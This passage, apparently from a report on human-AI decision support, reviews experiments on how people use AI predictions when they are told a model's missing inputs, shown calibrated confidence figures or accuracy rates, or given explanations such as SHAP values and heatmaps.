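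The researchers withheld three facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, a rating of the house's material and finish, and the type of heating. This lowered the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. They chose the houses so that the missing facts would have raised the predicted price for half and lowered it for the other half. Otherwise, people might have succeeded by always predicting a higher price than the model did.

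Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses, which served as training, and got no feedback on the last 12, which served as the test. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three displays:

- No prompt: nothing about what the model lacked.
- Initial prompt: a notice before the training that named the three missing facts.
- Repeated prompts: the same notice, then highlighting of the three facts for every house, with a reminder that the model did not have them.

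The repeated prompts changed how people reached their predictions. Holstein and colleagues measured how well the model's price and the three missing facts together explained each group's answers. Repeated prompts cut the unexplained variation to almost half. All of this reduction came from people who said they had spent a lot of time looking at homes online. Their answers suggest that, without the repeated prompts, many of them judged all eight facts for themselves, including the five that the model had already used. With repeated prompts, less experienced people instead made greater use of the material and finish rating, the most informative of the missing facts.

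The prompts did not significantly improve accuracy. People in all three groups came closer to the actual prices than the model did, by an average of $17,466 with no prompt, $15,560 with the initial prompt and $20,226 with repeated prompts. The average was highest with repeated prompts, but the data are compatible with either a modest benefit from them or none.

The most likely reason is that people in the group without prompts worked out for themselves which facts to use. Participants in every group learned to take bathrooms and the material rating into account, and 80% of all participants mentioned at least one missing fact when they described their method. They had only eight facts to scan, and they got immediate feedback on 12 houses during training. One participant who saw no prompt noticed that the model was sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off, and used it as a middle ground.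 Hotline staff may have hundreds of pieces of information, and in many jobs people do not learn straight away whether they were right. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to help more in such settings, which is plausible, but their experiment does not test it.

The initial prompt may even have done harm, since less experienced people who saw only that prompt made larger errors than those who saw none. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made them distrust the model without helping them correct it, and that the repeated prompts prevented this by keeping their doubt focused on three specific facts. The evidence is thin, because the difference was 0.035 standard deviations and barely significant. The analysis also accounted for differences between houses but not between participants, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

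Telling people that a model lacks some inputs can give them a reason to adjust its prediction, or an excuse to discard it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* gives another reason to take that risk seriously, citing earlier research in which users departed from algorithms that they thought ignored relevant costs or information.

One experienced participant in the house-price experiment, who had seen the initial prompt, wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", in part because they lacked information. Another, who had seen the repeated prompts, in effect applied the adjustment rule for missing inputs. This person started from the model's price, assumed that it reflected a typical number of bathrooms and average materials, and moved up or down according to how the house differed.

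Listing everything a model lacks can be unwise, as the heating variable shows. Heating predicts prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the material rating and 4.6% for bathrooms. The facts the model already used carried most of the same information. During training, less experienced people who had read about the missing facts tried to use heating but had stopped by the test, presumably because feedback had shown them it helped little. Ten of the 12 training houses had the same type of heating, which probably made it easier to disregard. Holstein and colleagues found no double counting in the test, but people who get no feedback might have kept adjusting for heating.

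Ideally, an organisation should therefore point out only the missing inputs that add information to the model's data. Inputs are usually missing because nobody has recorded them, so the organisation often cannot calculate which ones add information. The test on past cases can show whether people's judgement as a whole adds to the model, but not which of their observations makes the difference. Someone has to ask the staff what they notice and make an informed guess about how much of it the model's data already reflects.

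Prompting people to consider some of the inputs a model lacks could also make existing biases worse. For example, a doctor can observe a patient's emotional state and a model may not, but Holstein and colleagues warn that doctors may read it less accurately in patients whose background differs from their own.

### Different information and different abilities

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of complementarity, and telling people which inputs the model uses can help only with the first. The first is information asymmetry, where the person and the AI have different information, as when emergency doctors knew facts that were missing from a nine-input risk score. The second is capability asymmetry, where they may have the same information but process it differently, as when radiologists and algorithms read the same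 chest X-rays. Telling a radiologist that the algorithm uses the X-ray doesn't help her work out which X-rays she reads better than it does.

Hemmer and colleagues studied information asymmetry with an AI model that predicted property prices from a table of data. Participants saw the model's prediction and a photograph of the property, which the model could not use. Together, the participants and the model were more accurate than either alone.

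Their analysis separates two ways a person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone. An inherent gain comes from using the more accurate party's answer in each case. A collaborative gain comes from a joint answer that is better than both. In the worked example with A and B, the average error is 22.5 for the person alone and 39 for the algorithm. Always choosing the closer estimate would reduce the error to 14.5, an inherent gain of 8. Removing the remaining 14.5 would be a collaborative gain, which the person can achieve only by giving answers outside the range between the two estimates. In the property study, access to different information increased both the inherent potential and the gain people achieved.

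That study tested the effect of having private information, so it does not show whether people would have used the photograph even better had they known more about the model's inputs. Together with the house-price experiment, it shows that disclosure is not always necessary. People can sometimes tell what they can add, especially when their information is easy to distinguish from the model's data or they can learn from feedback. Disclosure can help more when the information is hard to distinguish and people cannot learn from feedback.

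### From two inputs to a real display

The 25% improvement comes from a task that suited input disclosure well. There were only two inputs, so one sentence told people which one the algorithm used and therefore which one it did not. The two inputs were independent, so people did not have to work out how much of B the forecast already reflected. The algorithm also made the best possible use of its input, so B was the only good reason to depart from its forecast.

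A real model can also use its inputs badly, for instance after customers' habits have changed. A manager who has learned to adjust only for missing inputs might then leave an obvious error uncorrected. The instruction to use only private information works well when the model handles its own inputs better than the person does, but it would be bad advice for the radiologists, who saw only the X-rays that the algorithms also used.

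The participants were online workers with no experience of the products. Experienced managers may have better private information and judge its value better, but they may also be more attached to their own forecasts. The house-price experiment gives some reason to expect managers to respond differently, since its experienced participants tended to set the model aside unless they saw repeated prompts. The 25% figure is good evidence that a single sentence can help, but it doesn't reliably predict how much one would help in a particular shop or clinic.

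Evidence from real businesses mostly concerns whether people's private information is worth using at all. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a chain of car-parts shops in the United States. Allowing people to adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92%. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, large suppliers or little sales history, where a model has less to learn from. People changed only the forecasts, and the algorithm still worked out the consequences for stock.

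The same introduction reports eight experiments by Flicker on a method that takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for bias and converts it into probabilities for different levels of demand. The method outperformed both the managers' own orders and orders from algorithms without their input. Flicker's experiments and Kesavan's field experiment both suggest that organisations can gain more from private information when people do not have to combine everything in their heads, though neither tested disclosure.

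A display for a real model also has to deal with the length of the list. Nobody reads 300 variable names before each decision, and the names in a database may mean little to the person who has to use them. It is shorter to say what the model lacks, but then the designer must anticipate what users might know. A sensible compromise is to group the inputs in terms that users recognise, add the date of the latest data, and name the two or three missing factors that staff most often know about. For the bottle forecast, the display might read:

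"This forecast of 100 uses price, season, weather and sales up to last Sunday. It does not use online interest, except where that has already affected sales. We suggest starting from 100 and changing it only if online interest this week is unusual."

The last sentence is included because people who were told only the name of the input kept averaging. The experiments suggest each part of this wording, but none tested the parts together. The results of the house-price experiment support showing the notice every time, although people may stop reading a notice that never changes. Highlighting the missing factor only in the weeks when it matters would be better still, but a system would need data on online interest to identify those weeks, and the model could then use that data itself.

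When a forecasting model has a known set of inputs, a firm can look them up and easily add a sentence listing them. Disclosure is harder for language models because they have no fixed list of variables. A firm can tell a manager which documents the model received, but the model may have made little use of some of them, and it may also draw on facts from its training that are in none of them. Some developers show the model's written reasoning instead, and researchers have tested this on people with private information.

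## Showing the model's confidence and past accuracy

A developer who cannot list a model's inputs can still measure how often the model is right. The display can give one figure for all cases, such as "right 80% of the time", or a separate figure for each case. Separate figures are more promising because they give people a reason to follow the model in some cases and not others. But they help only if they are accurate and people combine them sensibly with their own information.

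### What a calibrated probability means

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 70% of the answers marked 70% should be correct. If the model forecasts weekly sales as a range, actual sales should fall inside its 80% range in about eight weeks out of ten.

Many models' raw scores fail this test, but a developer with records of past scores and outcomes can correct them. The developer groups past cases with similar scores, works out how often the model was right in each group, and displays that percentage instead of the score. If the model was right in 70% of the cases it scored at 0.9, the display shows 70%.

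A model's confidence figures can be calibrated and still not help people tell safe cases from doubtful ones. For example, a model that is right in 80% of all cases would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every case 80%. A calibrated model that marks some cases 99% and others 55% is much more useful, because people can see which answers are more likely to be wrong.

A user with nothing to add should simply choose the answer that the model considers more likely. A user with evidence of her own should combine the two, which is easiest with odds. Suppose a fact-checker has to judge a statement, and true and false statements are equally common. An AI gives this one an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1. She searches the web and finds something that is three times as likely to turn up if the statement is false. If her evidence and the AI's are independent, she should divide the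 odds by three:

4/1 × 1/3 = 4/3

That is a 57% chance that the statement is true. Her own evidence suggests that it is false, but is weaker than the AI's, so she should answer "true". If the AI had given a 60% chance, the same evidence would have reduced it to 33%, and she should have answered "false".

Information that a person has and the model lacks can justify overriding the model, even when it is confident and well calibrated. Suppose that in each of 100 weeks a model is 90% confident that a shop will sell fewer than 120 bottles, and it is right in 90 of them. In 12 of those weeks the manager knows that a video is spreading, and 8 of the model's 10 errors fall in those 12 weeks. The model is then right in 4 of the 12 weeks with a video (33%) and 86 of the other 88 (98%). The 90% is correct across all 100 weeks, but the manager should not rely on it in a week with a video.

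### An experiment with 45,000 fact-checks

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people use calibrated probabilities when checking facts. An August 2026 revision added estimates for a newer model. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, from a collection in which 65% were true. For each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, with no written rationale, and a link to a Google search. They then gave their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as answering "true". They earned 35 cents per correct answer and learned the right answer after each statement.

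The probabilities came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the researchers calibrated them by the grouping method described above. They explained to participants that the figures were calibrated and checked that participants understood this. GPT-4o had no web access in this experiment, so people who searched could find evidence it lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues write V(x) for the share of cases people get right when they see the probability x. Someone who always follows the AI gets the larger of x and 1 − x right. Overall, the participants were right 73.5% of the time, and always following the AI would have given 73.3%. The two figures are almost equal only because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

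| Probability shown that the statement is true | Correct if always following the AI | Correct answers by participants, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved considerably on the AI's answers when its confidence was low, but they would have done better by always following it when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. An ideal user would do at least as well as the AI at every probability, so the participants must have given the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own.

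People cannot always improve on an AI's answer when its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

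### Too sure of their own evidence

People can give an AI too little weight because they distrust it or because they overrate their own evidence. The participants were too sure of their conclusions. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest among people who had not looked anything up.

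To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues had a second group judge some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The answers given without the probability show how good people's own evidence was, and comparing the two sets of answers shows how people combined that evidence with the AI's. A simple version of the analysis raises the odds from each source to a power, called its weight. An ideal user with independent sources would give both a weight of 1. The participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

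With these weights, the fact-checker in the example above treats the AI's odds of 4 to 1 as about 3 to 1, and her own odds of 3 to 1 as nearly 6 to 1. She gives the statement a 34% chance of being true and wrongly rejects it. If she gave the AI its full weight but still overrated her own evidence, her estimate would be 41% and she would still reject the statement. If she weighed her own evidence correctly but still slightly underrated the AI, her estimate would be just above 50% and she would accept it.

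Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by only 0.1. Ideal use of both their own information and the AI would raise it by 2.2 points. For people like these, more evidence that the AI is accurate would address the smaller problem. Showing them how often they are right when they feel certain may be more useful, though the experiment did not test that.

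Other users may have the opposite problem. An earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues estimated that professional radiologists gave a weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and only 0.26 to the AI's. One possible reason for the difference is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The estimates for the fact-checkers also assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. An organisation should therefore find out which mistake its staff make before it chooses a remedy.

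People also worked less hard when the AI was more confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% chance that the statement was true. This was partly sensible, since there is less to gain from checking a statement that is almost certainly true. But the reduced effort did some harm when the AI gave a statement less than a 25% chance of being true. For those statements, people's own evidence would have led them to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often than without the AI. Averaged over all statements, the loss was about 0.1 percentage points.

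If people's effort dropped more, showing them less could be better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters made better decisions with a less precise AI because they paid more attention. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that hiding or blurring the probability would help.

### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Once V(x) is known, researchers can use it to predict how well people would do with other displays. Suppose the AI gives half of a batch of statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. If people see the exact figures, V(x) predicts that they will get about 76% right. If they see only the batch average of 52.5%, it predicts about 63%.

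Agarwal and colleagues used this method to choose five policies. In two of them, the AI decides the statements it is confident about, and people decide the rest. If people see the AI's probability for the rest, the AI decides statements whose probability of being true it puts below 33% or above 69%. If they don't, the cut-offs are about 39% and 68%. In the other three policies, people decide every statement. They see no AI assessment in the first, the AI's exact probability in the second, and one of three signals in the third. The signals stand for "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", and participants saw them as 24%, 57% and 81%.

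In September 2024, the researchers tested the policies on 2,000 new people. Each judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. The accuracy includes the AI's decisions where it decided some of the statements.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
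| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All the predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than expected, probably because statements that the AI is sure about are also easier for people. As a result, the AI's probability improved people's decisions by about 3.5 points, less than the predicted 6.2. That is still a substantial benefit, and the three signals provided all of it, so a designer who needs a simple display can drop the exact percentages with little loss.

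Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about added another 2.6 points. Once it did, showing people its probability for the remaining statements made no detectable difference. The AI's probability for those statements is close to 50%, so people can learn little from it. A statistical rule that combined the AI's probability with each person's own answer was right 75.3% of the time, so better ways of combining the two would not have added much either.

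The participants were members of the public with a search engine, and nothing suggests they had strong private information about the statements on which the AI was confident. For the shop manager, the same policy would ignore what she knows in exactly the weeks when the model is confident but wrong. Before an organisation lets an AI decide the cases on which it is confident, the organisation should run the test separately on past cases of that kind.

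V(x) describes people rather than the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how the policies would perform with a newer model without recruiting anyone. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with access to the web:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
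| Share of statements left to people under the last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

(The figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from those above because they use a sample of 5,000 statements.)

With the newer model, requiring people to decide every case would lower accuracy by about three percentage points, and even the best division of labour would hardly improve on the AI alone. These estimates probably still overstate how much people contribute, because they assume that someone who sees a probability of 50% adds as much as with GPT-4o, which could not search the web. The newer model can, so it may already have found what people find in a search. The estimates probably also understate the model's accuracy, since the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

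### When the stated confidence is wrong

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve decisions when people give the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate fact-checking would be if the display showed every probability of 75% or more as 100% and every probability of 32% or less as 0%. If people took these figures at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for unaltered figures. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the display would hide the difference between a probable case and a certain one.

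Most miscalibration is accidental, and people have trouble noticing it. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw advice they believed came from an AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right only about 26% of the time.

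The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in the eight puzzles where the confidence label fitted the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In the seven puzzles where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points. People were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one when the label showed high confidence, and more likely to reject right advice when it showed low confidence. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, and whether the label fitted the advice affected those ratings much less.

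Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but they apply these terms to each puzzle separately. Calibration usually describes a model's accuracy over many cases, and a calibrated model will be wrong in one out of ten cases that it marks 90%. The first kind of label revealed whether the advice was right, which no real display can do. The gap between 20 and 2 points therefore overstates what a developer could gain by calibrating a model. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions and came in the same order for everyone, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty.

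The experiment is better evidence of how readily people follow a confidence label. Apart from the five medium labels, the label pointed the right way in 8 puzzles and the wrong way in 7, which is little better than chance. A careful user would have ignored the labels if they had known this, but the participants did not know, and the first three puzzles, which contained no wrong or misleading advice, may have encouraged them to trust the labels.

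In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of warning people when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They ran two experiments with 126 people each, in which participants decided whether a photo came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, people received no warning and no feedback. In the second, they read whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then practised on ten photos and learned the right answer after each.

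| AI's average stated confidence | Noticed the miscalibration, without and with support | Gain in accuracy from the AI, without and with support |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29%, 76% | 6.5, 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9, 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26%, 74% | 7.2, 8.0 points |

The support helped most people notice the miscalibration, but their decisions did not improve significantly. With the overconfident AI, they followed wrong advice less often but also used right advice less, shifting from over-reliance to under-reliance. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as in the other groups.

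The wording of the example may have contributed to this. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues described an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That is a gap of 20 points, while the gap for the AI in the study was 10, so participants who took the example literally would have corrected too far. But that cannot explain the result for the underconfident AI, where the same kind of example should have made people rely on it more. Participants apparently took any mismatch as a sign of a poor system. Correcting the figures before anyone sees them is much safer than asking each user to correct them mentally.

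An older experiment suggests that developers who can't correct an AI's confidence figures may do better to leave them out. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people identify objects in distorted pictures. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the AI was better than people, and lowered them by 23% when it was worse. The least accurate model was also the least well calibrated, so the drop may be due to poor accuracy, poor calibration or both.

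### Overall accuracy and known weak spots

An overall accuracy figure is easier to obtain than a calibrated probability for each case, but people often use it poorly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% before they saw its answer to 49.8% afterwards. If the AI's record held for these questions, most participants would have scored much higher by always following its answer.

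To study how people revise their views after advice from an AI, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to estimate the chance that the person in a photo was over 21, before and after an AI classified the person as more likely over or under 21. About half had read how accurate the AI was and how its creators had trained it.

Whether or not they knew the AI's accuracy, people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion. They changed them less when they were unsure, although people who are unsure usually have the most reason to change theirs.

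People can also judge an AI's accuracy from experience. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted advice more than the model's stated confidence did. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI succeed or fail revised their view of its accuracy in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the evidence justified.

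People may not pay much attention to whether an AI's errors are on easy or hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI to draw diagrams. They used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

A display can instead report the model's accuracy for each kind of case. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried this with 272 participants, who judged from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to group the people in the data by how often the first model was right about them. One display gave the first model's accuracy "for similar individuals" next to its overall accuracy of 80%. Each participant judged 40 cases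 and learned the right answer after each one.

| What people saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Their averages are slightly above the AI's 80%, so people and the AI together may have done slightly better than either alone. People who also knew the AI's overall accuracy followed it more often than people who saw only its prediction, and the increase was similar whether the AI was right or wrong. The figures for each case made people more selective. Seeing the accuracy for similar individuals roughly doubled the odds that people followed the AI when it was right, and almost halved those odds when it was wrong and the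 figure suggested it might be.

When the AI was wrong and the figure was reassuring, however, people's odds of following it rose by almost 90%. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the figures gave a warning for half of the AI's errors and false reassurance for the other half. A real display could do better or worse, depending on how well its developer can predict the model's errors. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar individuals led to slightly better calibrated reliance than showing ordinary confidence, but the difference was not significant.

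That display did not say what made individuals similar, so users could not learn a general rule about when to be careful. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied a method that teaches such rules for language models, for instance "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable". They judge a possible rule by two figures:

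coverage = errors of this kind / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers of this kind / right answers of this kind

Suppose a model makes 50 errors in a test, and 20 of them are among 50 problems about fractions. For a rule to reject the model's answers about fractions, the coverage is the share of all errors that fall under the rule, 20/50 = 40%. The error ratio is the ratio of wrong answers to right answers among those problems, 20/30 = 0.67. A rule with low coverage misses most errors, and one with a low error ratio makes people reject many right answers.

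In a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five kinds of problem on which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an error ratio of at least 0.5. Together, these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the later GPT-4o, they found only one such kind, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. If this trend continues, there will be fewer simple rules to teach as models improve, and developers will have to revise the rules with each new model. Automatic methods for finding the rules gave mixed results.

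Earlier researchers had taught people rules of this kind for a language model without improving their accuracy. In a new user study, Stringham and colleagues found that the teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but did not make their answers more accurate. One likely reason is that someone who correctly distrusts the model's answer to an equation may still be unable to solve the equation. A list of the model's weak spots is therefore most useful to people who can do better than the model on those cases or can pass them to someone else.

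## Explaining the output of a predictive model

A confidence figure can show a user that an output may be wrong, but it does not give her the reasons for the output. Developers add explanations so that she can check those reasons against what she knows. If the bottle manager learns that cool weather lowered the forecast, and she has just heard that next week will be hot, she has found an error that a confidence figure would not have identified.

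Someone has to calculate an explanation from a model that scores, classifies or forecasts, because the model can't explain its answers in writing as a chatbot can. There are several ways to do this.

### How the usual explanations work

Some models are simple enough to show in full. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a display can print the weights next to the inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model of New York apartment prices in which each bathroom added $350,000. Anyone who sees such a formula can recalculate the output and work out what would change it.

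A neural network can have millions of weights, and listing them would not explain its output. Developers instead run a second calculation that summarises how the output depends on the inputs. One method, LIME, varies the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Another, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the inputs.

Suppose that the bottle model uses only the weather and whether there is a discount, that all four combinations are equally common, and that it makes these forecasts:

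| | No discount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Cool week | 100 | 120 |
| Warm week | 128 | 132 |

The average forecast is 120, and the forecast for a cool week without a discount is 100. SHAP divides the difference of −20 between the two inputs by adding them one at a time. The average forecast for cool weeks is 110, so starting with the weather lowers the forecast by 10, and adding the lack of a discount lowers it by another 10. In the opposite order, the lack of a discount lowers it by 6, to 114, and the weather lowers it by 14. Averaging over both orders gives −12 for the weather and −8 for the lack of a discount. The manager sees these results in a short list or a bar chart, such as "usual forecast 120, cool weather −12, no discount −8". With many inputs, there are too many orders to calculate, so the software often estimates the averages.

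The manager could easily misread that list and conclude from the −8 that a discount would add 8 bottles to the forecast, but the table shows that it would add 20. A counterfactual explanation gives the second figure directly, because it shows which change in the inputs would have produced a different output ("with a discount, the forecast would be 120"). Both figures describe only how the model calculates, so neither estimates how a discount would affect actual sales. An example-based explanation instead shows similar cases from the model's data.

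An image has thousands of pixels as inputs, so the display is usually a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the output. One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small patch of the image, run the model again, record how much the score changes, and repeat this across the whole image. Faster methods work out the important regions from the network's internal calculations.

### What an explanation can reveal about an error

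For a given model, the explanation depends only on the inputs. Two cool weeks without a discount get the same forecast and explanation, even if the shop sells 100 bottles in one and 160 in the other. So an explanation can't reveal an error that comes from something missing from the data, such as the spreading video.

An explanation can expose other errors to someone who knows enough to recognise them. The weights in a formula can reveal a bad rule, such as adding $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. A list of influential inputs can reveal a wrong value, as with the outdated weather forecast. But the manager can't tell from the −12 whether cool weather reduces sales by 12 bottles or 40.

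A heatmap can show that a model responded to the wrong part of an image, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. If the heatmap highlights a spot on the lung, the radiologist knows where to look but still has to decide whether the spot is a lesion. If the model has missed a lesion, the heatmap may leave that area blank, which could falsely reassure her.

People who judge a model's output by how reasonable its explanation looks may accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. A wrong output can have a sensible-looking explanation, and the explanation for a right output can look odd because models sometimes find real patterns that people don't expect.

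### The average gain is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured accuracy on classification tasks with right and wrong answers. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations were more accurate than people without any support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, 4,589 participants).

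Most of that benefit comes from the predictions. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the predictions alone (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials, which covers things like how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded anyone afterwards. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, and they may have differed from the rest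 in other ways, but the pattern suggests that weaker methods exaggerate the benefit. The comparison with unaided people showed no such pattern.

The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The gain over AI alone was 0.11 for explanations that show the influence of each input, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the intervals for the last two are wide.

Haag's analysis left out forecasts of quantities, such as bottle sales, so its averages provide little evidence about them. Some of the comparison groups also saw a confidence score, so the averages partly measure what explanations add to that score. Still, the result is fairly stable. Five of the 68 estimates accounted for most of the variation between them, and removing these five left the average at about 0.10. Adding an explanation therefore changed accuracy little in most of the settings researchers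 have tested, though it had a large effect in a few.

### Following right and wrong advice alike

An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more, without helping them notice its errors. Take the yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI is right. Suppose that an explanation makes people adopt the AI's answer in a further share d of them, whether or not that answer is right. Their accuracy on these questions then changes by

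d × (2q − 1)

Suppose people are choosing between two answers, and explanations make them switch to the AI's answer in 10% of all cases. If the AI is right in 80% of those cases, accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If it is right in half of them, accuracy stays the same, and if it is right in only 30%, accuracy falls by 4 points. A study with a very accurate AI can therefore find that explanations help even if people have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

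Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved the accuracy of people working with an AI only in studies where the AI would have done better alone. They instead used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice made people more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

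Showing the whole model doesn't necessarily prevent this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. In the first experiment, one group had no model. The others all saw the same predictions, but their model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. They practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. For each of the 12 test apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

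People who saw the two-input model with its formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so the display helped them understand it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its formula. Following it more closely could have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were. They reported slightly more confidence in the model than the other group did, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so again people's stated trust did not match how much they relied on the model.

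The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and did not account for how few people could live there. People who saw the formula could see the cause of the error, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not see the formula. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model did best, and people who saw the formula made larger errors than those who saw only its output.

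Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula took up so much attention that people overlooked the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, when a note pointed out unusual apartments, the difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not largely disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw any model. Those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, which also fits this explanation. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the longest formula, with all eight weights, made larger errors in the first two experiments than the other groups with a model.

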